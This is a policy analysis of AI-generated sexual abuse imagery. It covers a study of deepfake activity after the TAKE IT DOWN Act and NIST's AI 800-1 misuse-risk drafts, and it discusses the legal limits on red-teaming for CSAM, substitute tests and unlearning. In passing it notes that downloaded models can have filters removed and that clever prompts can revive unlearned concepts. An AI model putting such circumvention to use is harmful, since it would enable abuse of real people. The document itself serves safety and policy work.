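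### Deepfake pornography after a new law and a closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether deepfake pornography declined after two events in spring 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider. The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the message board 4chan and two other sites, which they did not name.

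They used synthetic control. For each deepfake section of a site, they built a comparison from the site's other pornographic sections, weighted so that their combined activity matched the deepfake section's before the vote. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the vote. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections. The p-value is the share of sections with a gap at least as large, relative to how closely the comparison had matched before the vote.

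| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
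| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose clearly in the sections most closely tied to AI and did not fall significantly anywhere. The 4chan result is the least certain because there were only ten boards to compare, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.100. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for synthetic explicit images of someone, often a girlfriend, classmate or colleague.

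Some of this activity probably moved from MrDeepfakes, but probably not all of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. The comparison is rough, because posts on the two sites may not be equivalent and MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end.

The researchers' claim that the vote "caused" increases is too strong. Activity on Website A began to pull away in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a British deadline for platforms to assess their risks. 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April. The vote and the closure were also too close together to separate their effects.

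The study is good evidence that a well-publicised law and the loss of one large site did not reduce deepfake pornography on these three sites. It does not test enforcement, because the researchers saw no sign that the sites were removing images, and their data end in September 2025, almost eight months before the FTC could penalise a platform for failing to do so.

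## How NIST AI 800-1 places these harms beside weapons and cyberattacks

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance for developers deciding how to train and release "dual-use foundation models", the US policy term for large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. It applies at an earlier stage than criminal law, which mostly reaches people after they have made or shared an image. NIST's AI Safety Institute published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. Both mention CSAM and NCII alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but only the 2024 draft tells developers to consider CSAM and NCII when listing ways someone might misuse a model.

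### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) sets seven objectives. Developers should anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, put safeguards in place before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what they did. They start by listing "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model, for what task, and which model abilities they would need. Practice 1.1 advises developers to consider known risks where relevant, and names CBRN weapons, automated cyberattacks, CSAM and NCII.

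In NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the equivalent advice is in Practice 1.2, and its examples are only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the other references to image abuse survived:

| Part of the guidance | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Lists CSAM and NCII with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and deception | Same list without deception |
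| Scope | Gives CSAM and NCII as examples of current harms | Same |
| Example threats | CBRN, cyberattacks, CSAM and NCII | CBRN and cyberattacks |
| Limits of testing | Generating NCII may be unethical | Same |
| Example tests | No appendix on tests | Explicit videos of adults as partial evidence about minors |
| Data filtering | Remove known CSAM and NCII | Same |
| Appendices on particular threats | None | Chemical and biological; cyber |

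The change to the example threats may not mean much by itself, because NIST introduces them with "may include" and a developer can still add image abuse. The new appendices are better evidence of NIST's priorities. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the 2025 draft, says the appendices cover "high-priority public safety and national security domains". The chemical and biological appendix runs to 16 pages and discusses attackers' scientific training, their access to materials and the barriers a model might help them overcome. The guidance on image abuse is little more than a line on data filtering and a suggested test.

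NIST's synthetic-content report had already covered how to prevent both harms two months before the 2025 draft, which may be why NIST didn't write a third appendix. The 2025 draft also adds advice for websites that host models, app stores and companies that adapt other people's models. This matters for image abuse because offenders often start from a model somebody else built, so a hosting site may have a better chance of stopping them than the original developer does.

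### After the comment period

Public comments on the 2025 draft closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post updated in March 2026, describes the guidance as still active in August 2025, but this is weak evidence that anyone was working on it. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the draft's main legal bases, in the same month that NIST released the draft.

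The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The centre's remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit doesn't mention image abuse, which is easier to demonstrate than any of these because it already happens every day, though few people would call it a threat to national security.

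### Models too small for the definition

AI 800-1 takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers a model learns during training. It must also work across many subjects and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The definition gives CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control as examples of these risks.

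Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of the image model trained on parts of LAION-5B, has only about one billion parameters. In an endnote to the 2024 draft, NIST acknowledged that the guidance does not cover many smaller, specialised models that people can misuse, and gave "some generative image models" as an example. The 2025 draft makes the same point without the example.

NIST therefore lists CSAM as a harm to manage but leaves out many of the models that produce it. This gap is serious because, according to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. However, a general assistant that also makes pictures can still meet the definition, and image generators have grown since Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the largest may now qualify by size.

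A size threshold makes more sense for weapons than for image abuse. Useful help with a pathogen requires broad scientific knowledge, which small general models tend to lack, but a small image model can produce a convincing nude. For image abuse, it would be better to cover models of any size that can generate realistic pictures of people.

Kale and colleagues warn that large text models could also contribute to image abuse by writing nudification software for people who can't get a ready-made app. They add that criminals do not yet appear to be using automated code generation or AI agents for child sexual exploitation. If criminals start to, AI 800-1 would fit the problem well, because the model would be helping someone commit a later crime, much as it might help a hacker.

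### Threat profiles and marginal risk

Threat profiles are easier to write for image abuse than for weapons. A profile of a biological attack has to describe a long chain of tasks that few people have attempted, and the most relevant information may be classified. For NCII, the offender may be a classmate who uses an app to alter a photograph. NIST recommends basing profiles on real cases, and there are many cases of image abuse. In a Thorn survey cited by Kale and colleagues, one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

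The next step is to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. NIST limits the 2025 draft to this added risk and asks developers to compare their model with the tools an offender already has. The comparison is useful for weapons because it keeps people from treating a chatbot as dangerous when it only repeats what is in a library book.

For image abuse, marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Kale and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and others, write that AI-generated CSAM poses an "immediate, quantifiable marginal risk". That is convincing if the baseline is a world without image generators. But offenders now have many such tools, including most of the face-swap services in the study that Mai and colleagues describe, and one more may add very little risk. Every developer of a new service could therefore argue that its own service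 makes no difference.

NIST also advises developers to consider whether a model makes misuse cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale, which partly answers this argument. An image editor built into a popular social network can do all three, even if determined offenders already had better tools. In the Grok episode, for example, users didn't have to find or install a separate tool.

A low marginal risk also doesn't affect whether an image is legal. The developer of a chemistry assistant can reasonably argue that some information is already public and should stay available, but CSAM is unacceptable even if another model could have produced it.

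Risk thresholds raise the same difficulty. NIST's 2024 draft recommends that developers decide how much risk is unacceptable for each threat profile and weigh it against the model's benefits. CSAM has no benefits to weigh, which suggests a threshold of zero, but no known safeguard can guarantee that. If users made 100,000 attempts to generate CSAM and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 100 would still succeed. A company that bans all CSAM still has to decide how many failures would make it withdraw a feature.

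### Why ordinary safety testing fails

NIST recommends testing a model at its most capable, which can mean improving the prompts, connecting it to other software or training it further. A US developer who followed this advice for CSAM would be attempting a crime. NIST warns in both drafts that imitating an attacker realistically can be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical" and gives generating NCII as an example.

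Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do, mainly under US law:

| Group | Hold CSAM | Use fingerprints of known CSAM | Train a model on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

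AI developers know how to test models but cannot run the test. Hotlines have the images and the expertise to judge them, but are not allowed to generate new ones to see what a model can do. Police can both judge images and generate new ones, although Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical skill.

NIST's advice on red teams, the people who try to get past a model's safeguards, has the same problem. NIST suggests that companies waive their terms of service and legal liability for these testers, but a company's promise not to sue doesn't protect them from prosecution. Only legislation can do that, as Britain's testing defence will if ministers bring it into force.

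Developers therefore need a substitute test. NIST suggests checking whether a model can generate explicit videos of adults, as partial evidence of whether it could generate them of minors. A model that does this very poorly is probably not much use for making CSAM either, at least until someone trains it further. But success is weak evidence that a model could make CSAM, because a model can be built to make lawful adult content and still have good safeguards against depicting children. According to Kale and colleagues, some developers use such substitute tests and others avoid testing altogether.

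Substitute tests work better for weapons than for sexual abuse imagery. NIST's examples include testing whether a model helps someone make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one, and having novices carry out single steps of a laboratory procedure. Researchers can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Testers can learn a lot from these methods and stop well before anyone has a weapon. An image generator produces a finished picture from a request in one operation, so there are no earlier steps for a person to practise.

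This is also why uplift is a poor measure of image abuse. The user may contribute only a sentence or a photograph, and the model generates the rest. NIST is still working on the method. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, invited comments in November on a new draft.

NCII is much easier to test than CSAM, although NIST gives it as the example of an unethical test. An adult volunteer can agree to let researchers try to nudify a photograph of them. This shows whether the model can make such images and whether its safeguards work, and the result is not NCII because the volunteer consented. Researchers must still store the pictures securely and delete them if the volunteer changes their mind. A child cannot give that consent, so no such test exists for CSAM.

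NCII also resembles hacking in that both are defined by a lack of consent. A security company that breaks into a client's network with permission does much the same thing as a criminal, and NIST lists an authorised break-in attempt among its example tests. CSAM, however, has no authorised version outside a few legal exceptions.

Kale and colleagues propose research on tests that never produce a finished image. Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in stages, so a tester might inspect the process before a recognisable picture forms. A tester could also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it can combine children with sexual content, though Kale and colleagues found no research that used this method to audit models for CSAM. Both ideas are promising, but researchers would have to check them against models known to produce CSAM, which few people could do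 lawfully.

### Safeguards before and after release

Some of the safeguards in AI 800-1 suit image abuse well. A company that runs its own service can block requests, scan outputs and close accounts. United States law already requires providers to report CSAM, and hotlines maintain lists of known images, so monitoring for CSAM can build on institutions that have existed for decades.

These measures depend on the company's control over the model. Once people can download it, they can remove its filters or train it on new pictures. NIST acknowledges that developers then have very few ways to undo a release, and suggests training models so that later changes are less likely to remove their safeguards. Researchers have tried to build models that stop working properly when someone trains them for a prohibited task. Kale and colleagues point out that building such models often requires examples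 of the prohibited task, which developers can't lawfully collect for CSAM. A safeguard would also have to block the combination of children and sexual content without preventing lawful training on either subject alone, and hardly anyone has studied how.

NIST also suggests "unlearning", or removing knowledge from a model after training. Approximate methods adjust the model until it seems to have lost a concept, but clever prompts can sometimes bring the concept back. Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM requires exact unlearning, which guarantees that particular images no longer affect the model. The surest way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without those images, which can be extremely expensive.

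Their standard makes sense as a duty to the children in the images, but it would not prevent new CSAM, because a model can combine what it learned separately about children and sexual content (concept fusion). A method that weakens this ability, even imperfectly, may do more to prevent new CSAM than one that perfectly removes a few thousand pictures.

Hosting websites can also compare uploaded models with fingerprints of models known to produce CSAM. The usual fingerprints identify only exact copies, and Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop ones that still match after a model is slightly changed, as PhotoDNA's do for images. This seems one of the more practical proposals, because it doesn't require anyone to generate an image.

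### One list or separate treatment

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. If one model is certain to contribute to the abuse of 10,000 people a year, and another has a one in 10,000 chance of causing 100 million deaths, the expected number of victims is the same, but the two cases call for different work. A developer can count abusive images, change a filter and see whether the number falls, but nobody can wait for several pandemics to find out which protections work.

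This difference is a good reason to treat the harms separately. Weapons experts need access to secret information and spend their time on events that may never happen. Specialists in image abuse need lawful access to evidence, support for staff who view traumatic material, and close links with hotlines. If one team has to cover everything, it may rank the harms by their worst possible outcome, which would always put image abuse below the others.

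The main argument for a single list is that harms left off it get less attention. Kale and colleagues favour investing in several areas of AI safety rather than concentrating on threats to human survival, partly because work on CSAM could produce results soon. They also argue that methods developed under the strict legal limits on CSAM could help with less regulated problems. A test that works without producing the dangerous output would also be useful to weapons researchers.

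The 2025 draft still names CSAM and NCII in its introduction, but it gives developers little help in testing for them. Kale and colleagues argue that the legal limits sometimes make entirely new methods necessary, in response to the objection that child safety only needs existing methods applied more consistently. They are right about testing for CSAM, but the objection has more force for NCII and for companies that run their own services. The main obstacle at many nudification services is that the owners are unwilling to install ordinary filters.

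If image abuse is handled separately, nobody may take responsibility for it. CAISI evaluates models but has a national-security remit, while hotlines deal with image abuse but cannot test models for it. Kale and colleagues want governments to let approved institutions run secure, limited tests for CSAM, and to require an assessment of risks to children before an AI system is released. Approved testing should come first, because an assessment that relies on weak substitutes for it could give false reassurance.

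If NIST ever finishes AI 800-1, it could restore CSAM and NCII to the list of example threats and give them their own appendix. That appendix should cover small image models as well as large general ones, and it should give separate instructions for each harm, because developers can already test for NCII with adult volunteers, but most cannot lawfully test for CSAM.
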